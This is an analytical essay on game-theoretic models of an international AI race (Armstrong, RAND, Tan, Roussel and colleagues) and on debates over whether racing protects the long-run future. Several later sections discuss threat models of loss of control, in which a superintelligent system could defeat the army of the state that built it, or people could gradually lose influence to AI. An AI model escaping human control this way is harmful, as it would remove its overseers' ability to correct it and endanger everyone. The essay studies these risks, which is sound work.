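If the result is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The chance falls to 29% if e is 0.7 (v = 0.3), and to zero if e is 0.5 or less. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about its own carelessness. With five teams and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

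The formulas for all three levels of knowledge give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| v | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every row, although people usually expect transparency to calm a rivalry. The case where everyone knows everything shows why. Suppose the best team leads the second by Δ and has safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ, while losing is worth s(1 − e), so the second team is better off staying behind only if Δ is at least e × s. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e.

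When teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead can keep a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.8 would reduce that to 20%, but small leads are more common than large ones. Between two teams, the average lead is a third of µ, the maximum capability. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose the same moderate level of safety every time, whereas informed teams become reckless when the race is close.

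If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the greatest risks. A weak team can win only if all its rivals are even weaker, which is unlikely when there are many teams and skill matters a great deal. Adding teams can then make the race safer. With v = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

A later model, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualifies the result on information. It finds that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but have more reason to take risks when they learn that they are close. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory.

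Secrecy is a poor remedy in any case. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it interferes with building trust, and Rendall and colleagues add that it makes public debate about the risks harder. Rivals may also have some information about each other, but too little. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that see a competitor's internal progress only after a delay, when the competitor deploys it.

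The lesson about v is more useful because a state can influence how much its rival fears defeat, but cannot choose how difficult AI is to build. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing that fear by sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. For two uninformed teams with µ = 1, a believable promise that raised v from 0 to 0.5 would remove the 50% risk, even if neither side cared more about safety.

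### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game devised in 1950 by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray.

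In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries developing AGI face a prisoner's dilemma. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Countries that choose the same pace each have a 50% chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x.

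A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), the increase in its chance of being first times the advantage of being first. If this gain is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, accelerating against a cautious rival leaves the country worse off, so mutual caution is stable.

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2, so that the gain is 24. The payoffs to one country are then:

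| Cost of added danger (c) | Both cautious | It alone accelerates | It alone is cautious | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 30 |

When c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the two countries end up with 50 each instead of 60. When c is 30, each prefers to be cautious if the other is, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a coordination game or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a "trust dilemma" and think it describes the race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does.

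In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by breaking a promise to hold back unless something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty. In a trust dilemma, both states already want to keep the promise, but each needs to know that the other is keeping it. In that case, inspectors who could count a rival's data centres might achieve more than a threat of sanctions.

In both rows of the table, accelerating is the better reply to an accelerating rival, however large c is, because the model subtracts the full c from each country's payoff as soon as one accelerates. A second reckless project therefore adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, and it matters to the result. If one racer reduced each country's payoff by 30 but two reduced it by 60, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 6 by staying cautious and 0 by accelerating too. Mutual caution would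 then be the only equilibrium, and neither country would need to trust the other to be cautious.

In a second version of the model, countries develop AI in rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Countries also earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. With c at 10, accelerating against a cautious rival has a net benefit of 14 if AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in each round is 5%, mutual caution is stable as long as countries earn at least 0.74 more per round from it than they would from accelerating. If the chance is 50%, they must earn at least 14 more. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when countries believe AGI is close. It is unclear why they would earn more from caution before AGI arrives, unless haste led to accidents or a loss of public confidence.

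Countries that can respond to each other's past behaviour have another way to cooperate. Each can promise to hold back as long as the other does, and to accelerate for good after the first violation. This works only if each side can detect cheating, and it works better when the race will probably be long. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, extends a similar game to dangers that accumulate over time, and also finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

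*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online post, calculates the chance of doom at which the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that both sides get zero if neither builds superintelligence. A side then gains by racing against a paused rival only if the expected benefit of winning exceeds the expected harm from doom. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom must be below 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the chance must be below 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, below 1%.

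The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, because a state whose rival has paused is in no danger of losing. It does affect how frightening it is to trust a rival that might secretly be racing. One commenter also questioned the ratios, arguing that victory might be as good as doom is bad if the winner could gain the resources of much of the universe, or if a leader hoped to escape death from ageing.

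Some models rule out restraint by assumption. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any state that slows down alone becomes less secure, so both states choose less safety than would be best for the world. But this measure of security leaves out the danger of a catastrophe, which the paper treats as a more distant problem than domination by a rival. The model is a good description of governments that think this way, but it is not evidence that governments should think this way.

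### Shared ruin and the "suicide region"

One might expect states to stop once the possible disaster was large enough. Tan argues that they would not. His model has two states deciding whether to deploy AGI, which costs I and is worth V to a winner that takes the whole prize. The AI is safe with probability π. If it is not, both states suffer a loss of D, whichever of them deployed it:

Leader's payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I

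Follower's payoff = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it.

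If π is 0.8, I is 8 and D is 1,000, a state would rather lead than follow once V exceeds 10, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds 260. At V = 100, the leader expects to lose 128 and the follower 200, so both would have preferred that nobody deployed. If D rises to 10,000, the higher threshold rises to 2,510 while the lower one stays at 10, so a greater danger increases the expected loss without making states less likely to deploy.

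Rendall and colleagues expect that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger motive to lead. If it thinks its AI would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%, leading removes ten percentage points of risk, which is worth 100 when D is 1,000. The state would deploy even an AI that was worth nothing to it, to keep the rival from going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Both states can believe that their own AI would be safer, although at most one can be right.

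The cancellation depends on a strong assumption about waiting. The follower's payoff is what a state receives after its rival has deployed, so the comparison takes for granted that the rival will deploy with the same risk if the state does not. Let q be the probability that this happens, and assume that otherwise nobody deploys and both states get zero. A state should then deploy only if:

V > [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D]/π

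With the same numbers as before and D at 1,000, the threshold is 10 when q is 1, 35 when q is 0.9, and 135 when q is 0.5. If the rival would certainly wait, the threshold is 260 and the suicide region disappears. So the size of the disaster matters unless the disaster is equally likely whatever the state does.

Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect the peace to continue. His threshold for a nuclear first strike has the same form as the one above, with q set to zero. The difference between the two cases is therefore how a government expects its rival to behave, and it could be wrong about that. Tan's model also assumes that AGI gives the winner nearly everything, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute.

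One remedy that follows from the same mathematics is to make a state that deploys an unsafe AI pay an additional private penalty. The penalty would not cancel out, because the follower would not owe it. It would have to be 2D to match the danger to both states, but nobody could put up enough money to cover the ruin of the world, and no one would survive to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that developers put up a smaller sum beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

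Another remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received about 49% of V in the worked example, neither state would deploy before doing so was in their joint interest. Such an agreement would make v nearly 1, so it works like lower enmity in the 2013 model. Someone would also have to enforce it against a state that had just acquired a superintelligence.

Tan predicts that "warning shots", accidents that fall short of global ruin, would not slow the race by themselves. This would follow from the cancellation if the accidents only convinced both sides that D was larger. But an accident might also convince each government that the other was now frightened enough to wait, which would lower q, and the size of D would start to matter.

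### Racing or pausing

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each of two states can either race, with a 15% chance that its AI causes a catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its AI completely safe. After a pause, one of them still builds superintelligence in the end, but without any risk.

Four quantities determine the result. The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a state loses nothing by being defeated, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured on a scale where a safe victory has a benefit of 1. The greater the technological uncertainty, σ, the less the outcome depends on who is ahead.

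If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

Depending on these quantities, the two states face one of four situations:

- In "Safe Harmony", catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause.
- In "Trust", each state pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it does not.
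- In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races to overtake it.
- In "Preemption", both race, because each fears defeat more than it fears the added risk.

With W = 1, σ = 0.1, C = 2 and a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states pause, and the laggard has a 12% chance. By racing alone, the laggard can raise its chance to 38%. The risk lowers the value of a victory from 1 to 0.85 − (0.15 × 2) = 0.55, but the laggard's expected payoff still rises from 0.12 to 0.21, so it races.

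If the laggard races, the frontrunner can race too and keep its 88% chance of victory, or pause and accept a 62% chance. Racing gives it an expected payoff of only 0.45, because its own AI might cause a catastrophe. Pausing gives it 0.51, so it pauses. In this outcome, called Subversion, the overall risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both had raced.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the values of C at which each situation arises, with W still at 1 and σ at 0.1:

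| Capability gap (Δ) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A large lead can help the frontrunner to be responsible, because it can slow down and still expect to win. The laggard has less reason for caution. In this model, a weaker laggard is more tempted to race, because a risky project can harm it only if it wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky military technology, is more reassuring in some cases. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology until it has caught up.

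Lowering the winner's advantage makes pausing easier. At equal capability, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the C at which Trust begins from 1.6 to 0.8, and the C at which Safe Harmony begins from 8.9 to 5.9. Greater uncertainty also makes pausing easier, because cutting corners then improves a state's odds less. With σ at 0.2 and W at 1, Safe Harmony begins at a C of about 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it.

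The 15% figure is weakly supported. Roussel and colleagues set it above the typical median forecast of about 5% for extinction because their definition of catastrophe also includes a permanent loss of control. An older survey's estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. In the large survey they cite, at most about half of the researchers gave a chance of 10% or more, so the median answer was about 10% or lower.

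These surveys asked about the future of AI in general, not about a race between states. Respondents presumably expected some mixture of haste and caution. Their answers therefore don't measure how much of the danger comes from racing, and they don't support the assumption that a pause would eliminate the danger. If a pause left a 10% risk, it would remove only a third of the danger.

The same 15% also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, because the model measures both risk and speed by the safety the state gives up. A lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily imply that states would be more willing to race. With a 5% risk and equal capability, Trust begins at a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6, so mutual pausing becomes harder to sustain. But Safe Harmony begins at 5.2 instead of 8.9, because a state that pauses alone falls less far behind.

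The paper is a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed by May 2026. Two of its seven authors have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. These affiliations are a reason to look closely at the numbers the authors chose, but not to doubt the algebra, which anyone can check.

### Why the models disagree

A state that puts v at 0.85 would act differently in different models. In the 2013 model with two uninformed teams and µ = 1, it would take every precaution. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with equal capability and σ = 0.1, it would pause if it trusted its rival to do the same. In Tan's example, it would deploy its AI immediately, even though it expected to lose by doing so.

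The models agree that ruin can be worse than defeat. The 2013 model already made it worse whenever enmity was below 1, although Roussel and colleagues present letting C exceed the value of victory as an advance on that model. Converted to the 2013 scale as before, a winner-takes-all race with C = 2 has an enmity of one third. Tan allows ruin to be worse than defeat by any amount and still finds that states race.

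The models differ in how much a state can reduce the danger by holding back. Tan assumes that holding back does not reduce it at all, because the rival is about to deploy. He says that his model describes a race already under way, while the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins. In the RAND model, holding back prevents the danger only if the rival does the same. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state can remove the risk from its own victory whatever the rival does, so a frontrunner may pause alone.

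The models also differ on what happens if both sides hold back. In the online post, nobody builds superintelligence, and the world stays as it is. In the models by RAND and by Roussel and colleagues, one side still wins, so a state that agrees to restraint may still lose, though safely. A government that would accept a lasting ban might therefore reject a careful race it expected to lose.

None of this shows which game the United States and China are playing. We would need to know how bad each government thinks defeat would be compared with catastrophe, and what it believes about the other government. Rendall and colleagues point out that even those who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The two governments could therefore see themselves as playing different games, one a trust dilemma and the other a prisoner's dilemma.

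### The losses that states leave out

In all these models, each state's payoffs represent what that state wants. An equilibrium shows what a state would do to get what it wants, not whether doing so is morally permissible. A state that cared about different things would have different payoffs and might no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. This weakens the excuse, sometimes given for racing, that no rational state in a prisoner's dilemma could do otherwise.

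Treating each state as acting in its own interests is also a simplification. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party in the United States also has to win elections, which may favour policies that are bad for the country in the long run. In practice, a state's decisions may therefore depend on the payoffs to a few leaders.

Tan compares his equilibrium with the choice of a benevolent planner who adds up the payoffs of both states. The planner counts the ruin twice, once for each state, so AGI in Tan's example would have to be worth 510 to justify deployment, instead of 260. This is an improvement on a state that considers only itself, but the planner still leaves out people in other countries.

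The model of Roussel and colleagues can include them. Take two equally capable states, with W and C both at 1 and σ at 0.1. Since C is below 1.6, both race. Now let the American government give some weight, k, to the losses of people in other countries, who are about 24 times as numerous as Americans. Suppose they would each lose as much in a catastrophe as an American would, and do not mind which country wins. The cost of catastrophe to the government is then:

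C = 1 + 24k

This passes 1.6 when k is about 0.025. If the United States counted a foreigner's loss as one fortieth of an American's, it would be willing to pause whenever it expected China to pause. China has about 17% of the world's people, so foreigners outnumber its citizens by only about five to one, and its government would need a k of about 0.12. If both governments gave foreigners this much weight, the race would no longer be unavoidable, and whether it happened would depend on whether each trusted the other to pause.

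If the United States gave foreigners a weight of about one third, it would pause whatever China did. Knowing this, China would prefer to pause too, even if it still gave foreigners a weight of only 0.12. A pause by both countries would be the only equilibrium, even though neither government valued foreigners as much as its own citizens.

Counting future generations could have an even larger effect. Bostrom estimates that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ lives on Earth. A government that gave each of those lives a millionth of the weight of a citizen's would count extinction as the equivalent of ten billion more citizens' deaths, about 29 times the population of the United States. C would rise from 1 to about 30, far above the level at which a state pauses alone.

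But this calculation assumes that future people, like foreigners in the earlier example, would do equally well whichever state won. If a rival's victory would make their lives permanently worse, W rises along with C. As a government gives more weight to the future, its v moves closer to the value that a rival-led world would have for later generations. With equal capability and σ at 0.1, a state would join a mutual pause only if v is above about 0.61, and would pause alone only if v is above about 0.90. A government that expected a rival's rule to destroy half the value of the future would therefore keep racing, however much it cared about later generations.

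## 2024 to 2026: the argument that winning the race protects the long-run future

Supporters of racing fear that an authoritarian rival with superintelligence could rule the world forever, and that future generations might be terribly off under its rule. They conclude that concern for the long-run future is a reason to win the race.

The argument has five premises:

1. Superintelligence may give whoever builds it first a decisive strategic advantage.
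2. The first holder may therefore shape the long-run future of everyone.
3. An authoritarian holder could use AI to make its rule permanent.
4. A permanent tyranny over the world would be an existential catastrophe, because it would destroy most of what humanity could have become.
5. A lead gives the more careful side time to make AI safe.

On this view, competing preserves option value if all five are true. A democracy that holds back may leave the future to a government that would close off every alternative, while one that wins could still reconsider later what kind of future to build.

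### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version of this argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI until the company fired him that April. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, so he trusts in "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption" rather than claiming that Americans should win because their values are better. This is close to Bostrom's case for keeping humanity able to recognise its mistakes. A dictator who could crush all dissent would end that ability.

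Aschenbrenner has since become an investor. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that he was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on the same thesis, and Aalborg University in Denmark puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a reason to want others to share his forecast, though it also suggests that he believes it.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a related proposal in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wanted a coalition of democracies, an "entente", to secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI first and use it to "achieve robust military superiority". The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the dominance they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI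 Entente Delusion* that the strategy was fundamentally flawed and against American security interests.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei gave more space to the dangers. He still thought democracies could not simply stop, because authoritarian states would carry on. But he proposed denying those states advanced chips and using the time gained to build AI more carefully. He also wanted democracies to accept firm limits on using AI against their own citizens. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that Anthropic has a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, and that its products could help strengthen autocracy at home. By September 2026 Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down.

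The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also called for racing in November 2024, but out of concern for American power rather than the distant future. It compared its proposed programme to the Manhattan Project, and the programme would have given leading AI companies multiyear government contracts. Katzke and Futerman wrote a month later that the idea had not yet significantly influenced military or industrial policy. The commission's next annual report proposed a national goal for quantum computing. President Trump's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, used the same comparison with the Manhattan Project, but it aims to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI before China does.

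### Why AI might make a tyranny permanent

Hook argued in 1962 that nobody could overthrow a Communist world government, because it would hold all the nuclear weapons. The American economist Bryan Caplan, in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), looked instead at how totalitarian regimes had failed from within. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed when leaders who believed less in the system came to power. Caplan thought free countries abroad hastened this loss of faith by showing how far these regimes had fallen behind.

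Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He put the chance at only 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one.

AI could remove several weaknesses that ended earlier tyrannies. A dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire. In December 1989 the Romanian army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu, and his rule ended within days. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic forces that obey a single leader perfectly, and AI systems that check every citizen for dissent with almost flawless lie detection. AI could also do the work of scientists and managers, so the regime would no longer depend on educated people who might want a say in government.

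Succession is a harder problem, because even a dictator with a perfectly obedient army eventually dies. In "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that a regime could store a detailed record of its founder's values, or even a simulation of the founder's mind, and have AI systems interpret it. Digital records need not decay, because a computer can compare many copies and correct any that differ. If each of three copies has a one-in-1,000 chance of an error, the chance that most of them are wrong is about three in a million, and with seven copies it is about 35 in a trillion.

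Finnveden and his co-authors concluded that, with AGI, it would be technically possible for such an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, as long as it had no rival powerful enough to disrupt it. They did not claim that this was likely.

The error-correction argument works only if the copies fail independently, because comparing copies that share a flaw will not reveal it. A regime that wanted to rule through AI for a million years would also need the AI to do what it intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. A careless rival that won the race might therefore lose control of its AI before it could establish a permanent tyranny. Others would still have reason to fear the rival's victory, but that danger would be a reason to improve AI safety everywhere as well as a reason to win the race.

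Caplan's estimates also complicate the case for an American victory. He considers lasting totalitarianism 250 times as likely under a single world government as in a world that keeps all its countries, no matter who unites the world. A democracy that used its lead to take control of every other state would remove the foreign competition that has helped to end tyrannies.

Aschenbrenner would partly avoid this. Once an American victory was certain, he would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous technology. But the offer would leave the Chinese government free to use AI to make its rule permanent at home, over about a sixth of humanity.

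### How decisive a lead would be

A tyranny could become permanent worldwide only if its lead let it overcome every other state. Aschenbrenner's main example of what a technological lead can do is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but a US-led coalition defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. If superintelligence compressed a century of military research into a decade, a lead of two or three years would produce the same technological gap.

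Unlike Iraq, however, China has nuclear weapons, several hundred of them. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even these. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence had designed them. The attacker would have to stop nearly every warhead. If China had 600 warheads and the United States stopped 99% of them, six would still get through.

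The analogy with the Gulf War also assumes that a lead in knowledge quickly becomes a lead in weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think this unlikely because earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took a long time to change the military balance. A country needs large numbers of drones and missiles, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Aschenbrenner argues that AI would solve robotics too and that factories run by robots could then multiply rapidly, so his case depends on AI transforming industry as well as science.

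Keeping the lead would also be difficult. Catching up often costs less than advancing the frontier, partly because developers can train their own models on the answers of a competitor's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where level five would stop the most capable states. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is poor and warns that China could steal an American system and use it to start an intelligence explosion of its own. Racing without better security could therefore speed up the rival's progress too.

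Very rapid improvement might let the leader extend its lead before a rival could use what it had stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such speed would also make the AI harder to control, and without control the leader would have no decisive advantage.

In a later essay, Amodei cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI models are "tools of global and national strategic consequence". Such a tool could do great damage without allowing one country to dominate all the others. These objections don't refute the premise that superintelligence *may* give a decisive advantage, but a state that races could easily fail to gain that advantage.

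### War, loss of control and tyranny at home

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first holder a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But they argue that the power that makes winning attractive also makes racing extremely dangerous.

A nuclear-armed state that saw a rival about to make its deterrent useless might attack before the work was finished. It might not attack if it did not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat it. It might fail to notice the project, but the data centres and their power supply would be hard to hide. It might also hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then have to be so close that nobody had time for safety. If the rival could steal the technology, the leader would lose its advantage, and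 if it could not, it would have more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a preventive war would follow. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over an activity that looked harmless. But they add that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China, and that a race would make a crisis there more dangerous.

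In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that each power deter the others from seeking dominance by threatening to disable their AI projects, preferably by secret sabotage or cyberattack, with missiles only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but could not last, because better algorithms would eventually make huge, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. Deterrence could also go wrong if one side misjudged what the other was building.

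Hendrycks and his co-authors compared an AI race with "better dead than Red", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. They warn that if several powers risked losing control of AI rather than fall behind, the result would be "global Russian roulette". If three projects each ran an independent 10% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 27%.

A decisive advantage would also make loss of control worse. An AI system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that an advantage no rival could match in time would probably require very fast progress, which would leave the builders little time to find new methods of control as the old ones stopped working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to a slower danger. Even if every system does what its users want, competition could push states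 to hand over more and more decisions to AI until people had no real influence over them.

Even if the winning country kept control of its AI, a small group of officials or executives might use it to control the country. The system that gave the United States an advantage over China would give this group the same advantage over other Americans, making a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner hopes the American constitution will prevent this, but Katzke and Futerman answer that a race would require speed and secrecy, allowing little public oversight.

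This is a serious problem for an argument based on error correction. Still, a democracy starts with courts, elections, a free press and soldiers who may refuse an illegal order, so its victory is probably less likely to end in tyranny than a one-party state's. How much less likely depends on whether those institutions would still have any power over the people who control the AI.

To benefit from winning, a state would have to avoid war, keep control of its AI and preserve its own freedoms. If it had an 80% chance of doing each, it would have only about a 51% chance of doing all three. But this doesn't show that holding back is better, because some of these dangers remain if the rival races anyway.

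An example in Katzke and Futerman's own paper shows how a state could still decide to race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and expects a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either dominate the world or lose control. A US government that thinks all three outcomes are equally bad will build. On the scale used earlier, building is worth 0.9 and holding back is worth 0.8 + 0.2w, where w is the value of the future if China builds superintelligence. Holding back is therefore better for anyone who puts w above 0.5.

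### Whether a lead buys safety

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want to use a lead to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner says the leader could "cash in" part of it, for example by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion or by moving computing power to safety research. A six-month pause would leave a country with a two-year lead still eighteen months ahead, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind.

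Racing also leaves safety researchers less time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Suppose a country makes four years of progress in two while its rival keeps to the old pace. It gains a two-year lead but loses two years of research time, and it must use the whole lead to make up that time.

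This could still be a good exchange if safety research advances fastest once AGI exists, as Bostrom expects. But the benefit depends on the leader stopping, because much safety research consists of tests that show whether a system is dangerous, and these are little use to a developer who will carry on whatever the result.

Companies have sometimes used a lead this way. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to its own March 2023 account, the company began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This supports the claim that a lead can give a company time for safety research, but also suggests that the time runs out when competitors catch up.

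OpenAI is a less encouraging example. In 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to the team Aschenbrenner worked on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 report in *Fortune* that the company never kept this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team that year, while the company was still one of the leading developers.

The American government's record is also weak. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. In early 2025 the administration moved to dismiss federal employees still on probation, including most of those working on AI. It has also repeatedly loosened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200. Those sales gave up part of the American lead without using it for safety.

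A national lead may not improve safety if companies within the country are racing each other. The United States could be two years ahead of China while its leading company was only two months ahead of another American one. That company would still be afraid to pause unless the law made its competitors pause too. So a government that wants a lead for safety also needs domestic rules, which supporters of racing often oppose because they might slow the country down.

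Safety research can help even if the developer that did it does not win the race. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think AI developers should share safety solutions in the same way, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

### Whether China is racing

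Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge. He finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some may sincerely believe it, but technology companies also have an interest in exaggerating the threat because it helps them argue against regulation.

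Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments have invested relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still move between countries, and that developers let anyone download many of the leading models. A government determined to win would probably have tried to change this. The evidence is less clear for companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, described superintelligence as the company's long-term goal. A government could build on such an ambition, although it is not a state crash programme.

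In 2024, Aschenbrenner warned about what would happen if the Communist Party came to see AGI as decisive, though he never claimed that China was already racing. He compared China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 but became a strong competitor within about a year and a half. He also noted that in the previous decade China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States had in total. If one country holds back, the other doesn't have to, and a government can change its intentions faster than its rival can respond.

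Aschenbrenner also doubts that a treaty could prevent this. In the 1980s, the superpowers could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a little cheating would not have changed the balance of power. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, one secret project could overturn an agreement.

Katzke and Futerman reply that states could tolerate some uncertainty because a race is so dangerous for both. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2, and holding back alone 0. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. The threshold is this low because they assume that racing alone is worth little. If it were worth 9, the threshold would be one in two.

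Katzke and Futerman also expect states to be able to detect a superintelligence project, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They acknowledge that detection would become harder if developers learned to train AI across many smaller sites, or needed less computing power.

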